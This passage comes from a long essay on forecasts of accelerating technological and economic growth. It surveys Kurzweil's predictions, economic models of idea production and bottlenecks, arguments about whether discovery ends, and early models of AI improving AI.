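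In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 forecasts for 2009 from his 1999 book, and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by the AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong judged about half of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 to be right, and later judged more than half of those for 2019 to be false. Many of the forecasts were vague, and people disagree about whether a forecast has come true if the device exists only in a laboratory or sells to a few enthusiasts. This makes it easy for a grader to be generous, especially with his own forecasts. But getting half of a long list of specific ten-year forecasts right is still a respectable result.

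Kurzweil's best-known predictions are for years that have not yet arrived. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) cites his repeated claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". It also cites his prediction that the Singularity will come in 2045, when people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes an easier test, his $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that an AI will pass as human by 2029.

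In late 2026, Kurzweil's date of 2029 looks much less outlandish than it did to the neuroscientists and AI researchers who called it highly unrealistic. AI systems now write fluently and complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours. Doing everything that any person can do is a much higher standard, because it includes physical work and learning an unfamiliar job over months. Kurzweil also expected researchers to reach that standard by reverse-engineering the brain, whereas they built today's systems mainly by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text. Progress did not have to wait until $1,000 could buy as much computing power as a brain has, since companies run their largest models in data centres that cost billions. Chalmers warned in 2010 that software was the biggest bottleneck, which made hardware trends a poor guide to dates, though he also wrote that he would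 be surprised by human-level AI before about 2040. The period Vinge forecast ends in 2030, a year after Kurzweil's date.

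## 1990 to 2026: Economic models of accelerating growth

Kurzweil and Modis extended curves of past technology and disagreed about which curve to use. Economists in the same period modelled how such curves arise from the people who do research, the output that pays for them, and the difficulty of the next discovery. Their models give a condition under which growth accelerates, and researchers can at least try to measure most of the quantities in it.

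### Why more people meant faster progress

Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) bases its theory of growth on the fact that ideas, unlike most goods, are nonrival, meaning that many people can use the same one at once. A loaf of bread feeds one family, but any number of bakers can use the recipe. A company that wants to double its output needs a second factory and workforce, but it can use the same design in both factories. If it also improves the design, its output more than doubles. This is why a larger economy can grow faster than a smaller one.

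*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) used this property to explain the population record that von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted in 1960. In Kremer's model, people share a fixed amount of land, so each extra farmer adds less food than the last. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumed that whenever technology raised incomes, population grew until incomes fell back to subsistence. If output is A√N, where A is technology and N is population, then income per person is A/√N. For income per person to stay at subsistence, N must rise with the square of A, so doubling technology quadruples the population.

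Kremer also assumed that everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, which others can copy. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the population, N. In the example, population grows at twice the rate of technology, so population's growth rate is also proportional to N. This gives dN/dt = cN², an exponent of 2.

The table shows growth rates calculated from Kremer's population estimates, as Equitable Growth reproduces them.

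| Period | Population at the start (millions) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC to 10,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0004% |
| 10,000 BC to 1000 BC | 4 | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC to AD 1 | 50 | 0.12% |
| 1 to 1000 | 170 | 0.04% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 265 | 0.09% |
| 1500 to 1750 | 425 | 0.21% |
| 1750 to 1850 | 720 | 0.51% |
| 1850 to 1950 | 1,200 | 0.73% |

Larger populations did grow faster across a very wide range of sizes, but the fit is loose. Population rose 300-fold between the second row and the last, while its growth rate rose only 26-fold. Population also grew more slowly in the first millennium AD than in the millennium before it.

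Kremer's other test compares isolated regions, so it doesn't depend on the shape of this curve. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmanians had fewer tools than mainland Australians, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This order fits the prediction, but there are only five cases, and the larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

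The Malthusian half of the model has better support. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compared preindustrial countries and found that better land and technology had made them more crowded but not noticeably richer. The other half probably leaves out how hard it is for inventors to earn a living from their ideas. In the model in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999), the most important cause of the move to modern growth was a rise in the share of output that went to inventors.

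### One curve or several

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) thought that growth had accelerated in jumps. He divided two million years of world output into three periods of roughly exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and about every 900 years once they farmed. His best fit for the industrial period gave a doubling time of about six years. This is faster than the world economy has grown in any decade, because the fit treated the industrial revolution as still spreading. Growth in each period was over a hundred times faster than in the one before, and output multiplied by a few hundred before the next period began.

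If the pattern continued, another growth mode would arrive within about a century. Hanson elsewhere used a doubling time of 15 years for the present economy, and a hundredfold speed-up would cut that to 55 days. His own forecasts varied widely, which isn't surprising with only two past transitions to go on. He gave a figure of days in the abstract of his paper, and a range from one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message from June 1998.

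David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) returned to a single accelerating curve but added random shocks, so that a plague or an unusually good century wouldn't count as evidence against it. Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The estimated growth exponent was about 1.55, and in the median simulation output became infinite in 2047. With that exponent, reaching infinity in 2047 requires output to have been growing about 6.5% a year in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. Growth of 3% would put the date about 60 years after 2019. The median date is early partly because the world had already fallen so far behind the curve.

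Ben Garfinkel, in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, doubted that the ancient data can support any such curve. In Kremer's figures, population doubled every 1,850 years on average between 10,000 BC and AD 1, then every 1,130 years until 1500, which looks like acceleration. But if the population in AD 1 was actually 255 million instead of 170 million, the doubling times were 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth slowed. There was no world census at that time to rule this out.

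The output estimates are even weaker. Hanson (2000) explains that the economist Brad De Long found a straight-line relation between income and population growth from about 1850 to 1950, then used it to infer earlier incomes from population estimates. A curve fitted to those incomes therefore partly reflects the relation De Long assumed. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, one modeller conceded that the data are so bad that elaborate statistics may add little to an informal argument.

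Researchers agree that growth is far faster now than it was in 5000 BC, but they disagree about whether a steady mechanism or a few exceptional events caused the rise. If Kremer is right about the mechanism, acceleration is normal and the lack of it since about 1960 needs explaining. On Garfinkel's reading, the industrial revolution was a single break, and we can infer little from history about when another will come.

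### Ideas that get harder to find

The post-war record was a problem for Romer's theory too. In his equation, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of American scientists and engineers in research had risen about fivefold since 1950, from under 200,000 to nearly a million in the late 1980s, and growth had not sped up at all. He proposed a more general equation:

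dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling progress takes four times as many researchers, because some of them are pursuing the same discovery. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When A doubles, L^λ must rise by a factor of 2^β to keep the percentage growth rate the same.

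Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this effect by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. Keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in growth per researcher for crop yields and medical research. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet growth had slowed somewhat.

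Research has become harder more slowly for chips than for the whole economy, although the eighteenfold figure for chips is the most quoted. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those decades, so each doubling required about 14% more researchers than the last, which gives a β of 0.2 if λ is 1. For the whole economy β is about 3, so each doubling of technology would require eight times as many researchers as the last. The same equation therefore gives very different prospects for different fields, and researchers have since applied it to AI itself.

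One objection is that the study treats progress as constant only when percentage gains are constant. If each researcher adds the same absolute amount, such as a year of life or a bushel per acre, research productivity falls by this measure even though nobody is getting worse at research. The objection changes what "harder" means, but exponential growth still requires percentage gains. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) compared this to the Red Queen's race in Lewis Carroll, because society has to run faster and faster just to keep growing at 2% a year.

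### Why the acceleration stopped

If the number of researchers in Jones's equation depends on technology, and rises by a factor of 2^m whenever A doubles, the growth exponent becomes 1 − β + λm. Growth speeds up only if this exponent is above 1, which requires λm to be greater than β. That is, each doubling of technology has to supply more extra research than the next doubling needs.

For most of history m was large, because better technology fed more people. Once richer families began to have fewer children, m fell to zero or below, and the exponent fell to at most 1 − β.

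Growth continued because countries found other ways to add researchers. They sent more citizens to university and put a larger share of workers into research, and new research powers such as China joined them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that world research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If λ is 1 and β is 3, this allows technology to improve by at most 1.7% a year. Once the share of people in research stops rising, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population, which has stopped growing in many countries.

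### Machines that do research

AI could increase m again, because an economy can build machines much faster than it can raise people. If machines can do research, more output pays for more machines, which produce more ideas, and those ideas raise output further. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that explosive growth is possible if machines take over all the work of making both goods and ideas.

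The result depends surprisingly little on how hard ideas are to find. Suppose machines do all the work, so output is A × K, where K is the number of machines. If people reinvest a share s of output in new machines and no machine wears out, K grows at the rate sA. With λ at 1 and research effort proportional to K, the equations have a path on which A grows at the rate sA/(1 + β). A higher β slows the whole process but leaves the exponent at 2, so A still becomes infinite at a finite date. This holds as long as people can keep adding machines without running short of energy, materials or space.

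Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as world output rising by 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years. He judged it plausible in this century, largely because a workforce of machines would restore the old feedback in which greater output led to more ideas. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, considered nine objections, including regulation and slow adoption. They thought most of these were unlikely to be decisive, but that high confidence in explosive growth was also unjustified.

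### When a tenth of the work stays slow

Economists and AI researchers are most divided over the objection that bottlenecks limit acceleration. Suppose that a research project takes ten years and machines can speed up nine-tenths of the work. If they do that part ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 years, a speed-up of 5.3. If they do it a hundred times faster, the speed-up is 9.2. Even if they do it instantly, one year of slow work remains, so the speed-up can't exceed ten. The same arithmetic limited Licklider's gain from computers to a factor of 6.7.

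A tenfold speed-up of research would still be extraordinary, but the speed-up can't be infinite. Its limit depends entirely on the slowest part of research, such as waiting for a crop to grow or for patients in a trial to recover.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) asked whether the American economy showed any sign of escaping such bottlenecks. As he put it, consumers may love their iPhones but can't eat what the phones produce. Cheap computing leads to explosive growth only if people and firms can use it in place of other things.

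The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly firms shift toward computing as it gets cheaper. If the elasticity is above 1, computing's share of their costs rises, and the economy increasingly consists of its fastest-improving part. If it is below 1, that share falls, and the slow-improving parts eventually limit growth. Nordhaus simulated the first case with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed workforce, and machines that improve by 10% a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that the rate of innovation never changes in this simulation, so all the acceleration comes from shifting work to machines.

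Nordhaus then looked for seven signs that an economy is on such a path.

| Sign | American record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards industries with fast productivity growth | No such shift | Negative |
| Productivity growth rises | Averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, drifting down | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
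| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% afterwards | Negative |
| The stock of capital rises rapidly relative to output | Fell slowly from 1960 to 2012 | Negative |
| Information technology and other intellectual property make up more of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth rises | 2.6% a year in private business in the 1990s, then 1.5% | Negative |

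He counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity, and in his simulation growth passed that rate when capital's share of income passed about 80%. If the recent trend continued, the American share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The other positive sign implied a date more than a century away.

These tests are good evidence that computers had not started an explosion by 2014, but they are a poor guide to when one might start. Nordhaus called his extrapolation "primitive", and a straight line is an odd way to project a process that speeds up by definition. The data also predate general-purpose AI. More recent figures don't change the result much, however. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a study of how machines have taken over work since 1950, reports that capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that rate it would reach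 80% in about 2120.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti treat the economy as a chain of tasks, all of them essential. The usual illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers built from an enormous number of working parts and which broke apart in 1986 because one rubber seal failed. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of

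(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Tasks that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% of costs | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% of costs | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The middle column shows the simple bottleneck arithmetic. Jones and Tonetti think an elasticity of 0.3 is closer to the truth, so infinite amounts of software would make the country about 1% richer. Their evidence for a low elasticity includes the history of computers. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), the slides for a talk in May, shows that computing's share of American output has stayed below 5% since 1985. Computers are now everywhere, but falling prices offset the growing quantities. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI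 modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's point that the computer on a desk today is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but the person using it is not 100 million times more productive.

The table is calculated as if the people whose tasks disappear stay idle. If all of them could do the remaining tenth of the work as well as the people already doing it, that tenth would have ten times as many workers, and output would rise another tenfold. But it's doubtful that they could do surgery or chip design that well, and extra workers don't make a clinical trial finish sooner.

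To find out how important automation has been, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several American industries and judge what fraction of each task machines did in each year. By this count, machines did a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On the tasks they do, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the United States would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, because the tasks still done by people would have been weak links that limited the gains from better machines.

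Jones and Tonetti rightly call this measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They then let automation feed back into research and ran two versions of the model. In one, machines keep improving at the rate they have across business as a whole. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without any acceleration. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Jones's slides from May give higher growth for this version, 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. This version starts with growth of more than 4% in 2020, about twice the actual rate, so the American economy is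 already behind this projection.

The versions differ in whether they meet the condition for acceleration. With β at 3, each doubling of ideas must raise output enough to support eight times as much research. In the slow version, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and in the long run a doubling of ideas raises output about sevenfold. In the fast version, it raises output about 70-fold. The slow version is so close to the threshold that growth would eventually climb to 19% a year without exploding, though only after centuries. If a doubling of ideas raised output 6.5-fold instead, that growth rate would be halved, while a slightly larger rise, above eightfold, would make growth explode.

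Jones and Tonetti also tried a slow version in which machines can eventually do everything and another in which 3% of tasks always need people. Growth explodes in the first version but eventually falls to 0.5% a year in the second, the rate at which they assume people improve. The two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so an economist could not tell from this century's growth statistics which one the world was on.

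### How long the links stay weak

Other economists expect even less in the near term. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply in which Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7. Many AI researchers expect far more. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of this gap to how seriously each side takes weak links.

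Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) is the most direct reply to Jones and Tonetti. It accepts that weak links limit growth but predicts that people will stop being the weak links. On this view, a low elasticity slows the economy only because people, who improve slowly, do the remaining tasks. If robots can do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, the remaining limits will be things like energy, and growth could reach at least 30% a year by 2040. It argues that the historical data can't show this because they end between 2017 and 2023, before learning systems that transfer skills between tasks had much effect on the economy.

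The real disagreement is more about robots than about economics. In Jones and Tonetti's slow version, machines don't match people at general labour until the 2040s or later. Their examples of tasks that are hard to automate are mostly physical or personal, such as rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor's main evidence for a faster timetable is METR's record of rising time horizons, which measures software tasks, so extending it to wiring and nursing is a guess. Jones replies with the example of self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since they finished a desert race organised by the American military in 2005.

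Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind take a position between the two in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because friction in any finite system usually slows growth into an S-curve long before the singularity. But they add that nobody knows at what point this friction will set in when AI automates AI research. An economy that grew tenfold before levelling off would be consistent with both this account and most of the bottleneck argument.

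Weak links may slow the benefits of AI without slowing its dangers. A new drug reaches patients only if every step from the laboratory to the pharmacy works, whereas an attacker can do harm by breaking a single link. Jones gives the example of an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering. It would add little to output, but someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

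## 1996 to 2026: Whether discovery comes to an end

Economists who measure how hard ideas are to find usually assume that enough extra research can make up for the difficulty. But if there are only a limited number of important things to discover, even unlimited research would eventually run out of them.

### Horgan's case for an end

The science journalist John Horgan argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that the greatest discoveries, such as evolution and the structure of DNA, can happen only once. The mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange had said much the same about Newton's theory of gravity two centuries earlier. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* quotes him as saying that "we cannot find more than once a system of the world to establish."

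Horgan's claim was mainly about pure science, the attempt to understand the universe and our place in it. He expected researchers to keep adding detail to the existing picture without replacing it. The biggest remaining questions, such as why there is something rather than nothing, might have no testable answer. *Is Science a Victim of its own Success?* (Horgan, 1996) called work on such questions "ironic science". He thought it could keep a sense of wonder alive, as art and philosophy do, but couldn't establish the truth.

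His main example was superstring theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings. Probing the strings directly would probably take about 10^15 times the collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator. A collider that powerful, built with the same magnets, would need a ring about 2,500 light-years around. Physicists may still find a cleverer test, but they have been looking for decades without success.

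Horgan, in *The Final Frontier*, recalls that the physicist David Lee said at the 1996 Nobel festivities that reports of science's death were greatly exaggerated. Two years later, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. North Coast Journal calls this a profound discovery that proved Horgan wrong, but says nothing comparable has been found in the decades since. Physicists detected the Higgs boson in 2012 and gravitational waves in 2015, but theorists had predicted them in 1964 and 1916. In Flux's *Uncertainty makes science powerful — and incredibly vulnerable* (2026), Horgan declined to retract his thesis.

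Thirty years with few revolutions is weak evidence that none are left. Almost 180 years passed between Newton's theory of gravity and James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Lagrange had a better case than Horgan, because Newton's theory had passed every test for a century. Einstein still replaced it in 1915.

Even if Horgan is right, technology could keep improving for a very long time. Engineers used the quantum mechanics of the 1920s to build the transistor, and they are still finding new uses for the theory a century later. Noahpinion predicts that AI will bring a golden age of science because the number of researchers will no longer depend on the number of trained people. More researchers would help if the remaining great discoveries are hard to make, but not if none remain.

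Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* doubts that more AI of the present kind would produce scientific revolutions. Maxwell replaced a patchwork of laws with four short equations. They implied that invisible waves could travel through space, and those waves later became the basis of radio. A system trained on the measurements of Maxwell's time might have predicted them perfectly without leading anyone to radio. The AI-assisted proofs of 2026 don't settle whether such AI could produce a revolution, because they mostly answer questions that people had already asked.

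### More combinations than anyone can test

A finite number of basic laws can still allow an enormous number of inventions. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. With n ideas there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 ideas make 45 pairs and 1,000 make almost half a million. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by people's ability to produce ideas than by their ability to make them usable.

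Suppose researchers start with 20 ideas and one pair in ten yields a useful new idea. The table shows how many ideas they have if they can test every pair, 100 pairs a year, or 100,000 pairs a year.

| Year | Every pair | 100 pairs a year | 100,000 pairs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 39 | 30 | 39 |
| 2 | 94 | 40 | 94 |
| 3 | 457 | 50 | 457 |
| 4 | 10,400 | 60 | 10,400 |
| 5 | 5.4 million | 70 | 20,400 |

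Growth is faster than exponential if researchers can test every pair of ideas. If they can test only 100 pairs a year, they gain ten ideas a year, no matter how many pairs remain untested. An AI that made testing a thousand times faster would move them from the third column to the fourth. They would have four years of explosive growth and then gain 10,000 ideas a year, so their percentage growth rate would fall again. To keep that rate up, testing capacity has to keep growing, which could happen if some of the new ideas improve the AI.

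The example also assumes that later combinations are as good as earlier ones. Jones treats each combination as a recipe whose productivity is a random draw, so people make progress by finding a recipe better than the best so far. If very good recipes are exponentially rare, the best of 1,000 is on average about 7.5 times as productive as a typical recipe, the best of a million 14.4 times, and the best of a billion 21.3 times. Each thousandfold increase in testing therefore adds about the same amount. Steady exponential growth is still possible, but the number of recipes people test has to grow explosively, for instance by doubling with every new ingredient. If outstanding recipes are more common than this, a thousandfold increase in testing can multiply the best result instead of adding to it.

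In mathematics, one kind of processing had become cheap by 2026. OpenAI reported solutions to ten long-standing problems for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it within about a day.

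Understanding the result will take longer. Alpöge said that he hadn't yet mastered much of the mathematics around the proof and that his work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages. Reading them at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years. Mathematicians will probably simplify the argument, and AI systems may be able to build on it before people understand it. But mathematics is unusually easy to speed up because a computer can check a finished proof, while testing whether two drugs are safe together still requires patients and time.

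### Deutsch's unlimited explanations

The physicist David Deutsch went much further than Weitzman. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people with the right knowledge can achieve anything that the laws of physics don't forbid. He reasoned that if no amount of knowledge would let people make a particular physical change, such as turning sand into a computer, with a given amount of time and resources, that would be a regularity of nature and so a consequence of some physical law. Any change that no law rules out must therefore be achievable.

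Deutsch added that people can in principle understand anything that has an explanation, using computers and written records where their memory or speed falls short. He argued that the search for explanations never ends because each solution raises new problems. He answered Horgan with the example of Lagrange, who believed that the system of the world was complete when he reformulated Newton's mechanics. Lagrange's reformulation helped later physicists replace Newton's mechanics.

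This is a good argument against assuming a problem is unsolvable just because nobody has solved it. It is much weaker as a forecast, because having the right knowledge may be the hardest part. No law of physics forbids anyone from typing the correct 200-bit password. But if guessing is the only way to find it, even a computer that made 10^40 guesses a second, roughly the limit for a kilogram of ordinary matter, would need about 2.5 trillion years on average. Deutsch could reply that physics does forbid finding the password within a year with that computer. That would save his principle, but people would then have to work out what physics forbids before they could tell which goals are achievable.

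Endless discovery can also be extremely slow. If the first discovery takes a year and each one after that takes twice as long as the one before, there is no last discovery, but people make only nine in the first thousand years. Deutsch didn't think progress was inevitable, and argued that most past societies had suppressed new ideas.

New knowledge doesn't always bring more power. Newton's physics set no limit on a spacecraft's speed. Einstein's theory helped explain nuclear energy, but also showed that nothing can travel faster than light. A future theory might remove some of the physical limits on computing and expansion, or add new ones.

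### Limits on any reasoner

Some limits apply however intelligent the reasoner is. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If someone wrote such a checker, they could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the result. This second program runs forever if the checker's answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever", so the checker is wrong either way. The proof doesn't depend on how the checker works, so it also applies to a superhuman AI. But it rules out only a method that works for every program, and engineers can still prove that many particular programs stop.

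Other problems have solutions that take too long to find. In 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science, the task is to set switches on or off to satisfy a set of conditions, each involving at most three switches. With 100 switches there are about 10^30 settings, and a laptop that checked 10^13 of them a second would need four billion years. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which even the best method for 3-SAT takes exponentially longer as switches are added. Researchers used this unproved assumption in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems were hard too.

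In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms found by AI that contradict the hypothesis. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reports that outside experts had not given a verdict by 7 November. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, accept the refutation but show that it changes surprisingly little. The new algorithms take time

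2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where n is the number of switches and O stands for an unspecified constant factor. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. It still grows faster than n^0.99, or any other power of n below 1. A weaker hypothesis from 1990 therefore remains plausible, and most of the old results hold with slightly different exponents.

Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm offers no practical gain on any problem that could fit in the universe. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a preprint written with Claude, Majdoddin (2026) estimates that no algorithm built like Anthropic's can beat existing methods on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 switches. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms.

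AI may also have confirmed a limit of this kind. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that both companies published proofs in November that certain simply defined algebraic formulas cannot be calculated efficiently. Anthropic's proof passed several independent computer checks, but there was no public record of a full review by human mathematicians. The more famous P versus NP question, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open.

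These limits usually apply to the hardest cases, so they are less restrictive in practice than they seem. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often need far less computing than the worst case. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) similarly argues that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people hoped would follow if P equalled NP, while encryption remains secure.

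Chaotic systems limit prediction in a different way, because small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only 20 days, and instruments a million times more precise extend it by 40. Greater intelligence can't supply the missing measurements, although people can sometimes steer a chaotic system with frequent small corrections instead of predicting it far ahead.

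Reasoning alone also can't determine which theory is true when several fit everything known so far. An experiment with a yes-or-no result can at best halve the number of competing theories, so choosing among a million equally plausible ones takes about 20 experiments. A brilliant scientist might need 20 where an average one needs thousands. But if each experiment takes a year and its design depends on the previous result, even a perfect reasoner needs about 20 years. A simulation can replace an experiment only if researchers already know enough to make it accurate.

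Intelligence has a maximum on at least one scale. The Legg–Hutter score measures an agent's average performance on every task a computer could define, weighted towards simpler tasks. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and achieves the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real systems can only approximate it. On this scale, machines could keep getting more intelligent forever, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

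### Technological maturity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the end point of practical progress "technological maturity." In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he defined it as a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels. He also conjectured that people will eventually gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide, unless they effectively stop research.

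Some technologies are already fairly close to such a maximum. The best gas-fired power stations turn about 64% of their fuel's energy into electricity. With gas entering the turbine at about 1,600°C, the thermodynamic limit is about 84%, so no future design could get a third more electricity from the same fuel at that temperature.

Computing may have a similar example in matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in running a neural network. With the method taught in schools, doubling the width of the matrices multiplies the work by eight. The best earlier algorithms reduced that factor to about 5.2 for very large matrices. Root.cz reports that OpenAI has published a proof that the lowest possible factor is about 4.8. If the proof is right, researchers can still make the calculation more efficient with better chips and programs, but they will not find an algorithm that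 scales better than that.

Deutsch's view suggests the objection that nobody can list every possible capability in advance. An engineer in 1800 could have imagined a better steam engine but not a quantum computer. New kinds of technology might therefore keep appearing long after the old ones reach their limits. Bostrom's idea can allow for this, because every new technology would still use energy, matter and time. But maturity would be hard to recognise, since a civilisation that had stopped improving might have missed an important idea.

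Mathematics would continue after maturity. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list leaves some true statements unprovable. Mathematicians can add one of these statements as a new axiom, but others will remain. Most of the resulting theorems would probably have no practical use. Art could also continue. Ignoring rhythm, 12 pitches allow about 10^54 melodies of 50 notes, though most would be dull and listeners would have to find the good ones.

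People may also keep doing things that machines do better. Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* points out that more people play chess than ever, years after computers became unbeatable.

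## 2010 to 2026: Models of AI that improves AI

Even if discovery has an end, how quickly AI could approach it depends largely on the loop Good described in 1965, in which machines design better machines. Good never showed how much each machine would improve on the last. Since 2010, philosophers and economists have tried to do so, first with arguments and later with equations whose terms researchers can estimate.

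### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument as a set of explicit premises. He argued that people will build AI at the human level, that this will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and that this in turn will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The last step relies on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence rises a thousandfold in 73 generations.

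If each improvement were only 95% as large as the one before (10%, then 9.5%, then about 9%), intelligence would never exceed about seven times its starting level.

Chalmers defended the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He argued that a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person let Turing design a computer, while the average person would design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this example comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through dozens of generations. Thorstad also thinks that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could restate his thesis in terms of design ability alone, but then Turing's computers are a poor example, because they didn't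 design anything.

### When harder ideas stop the loop

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the researchers.

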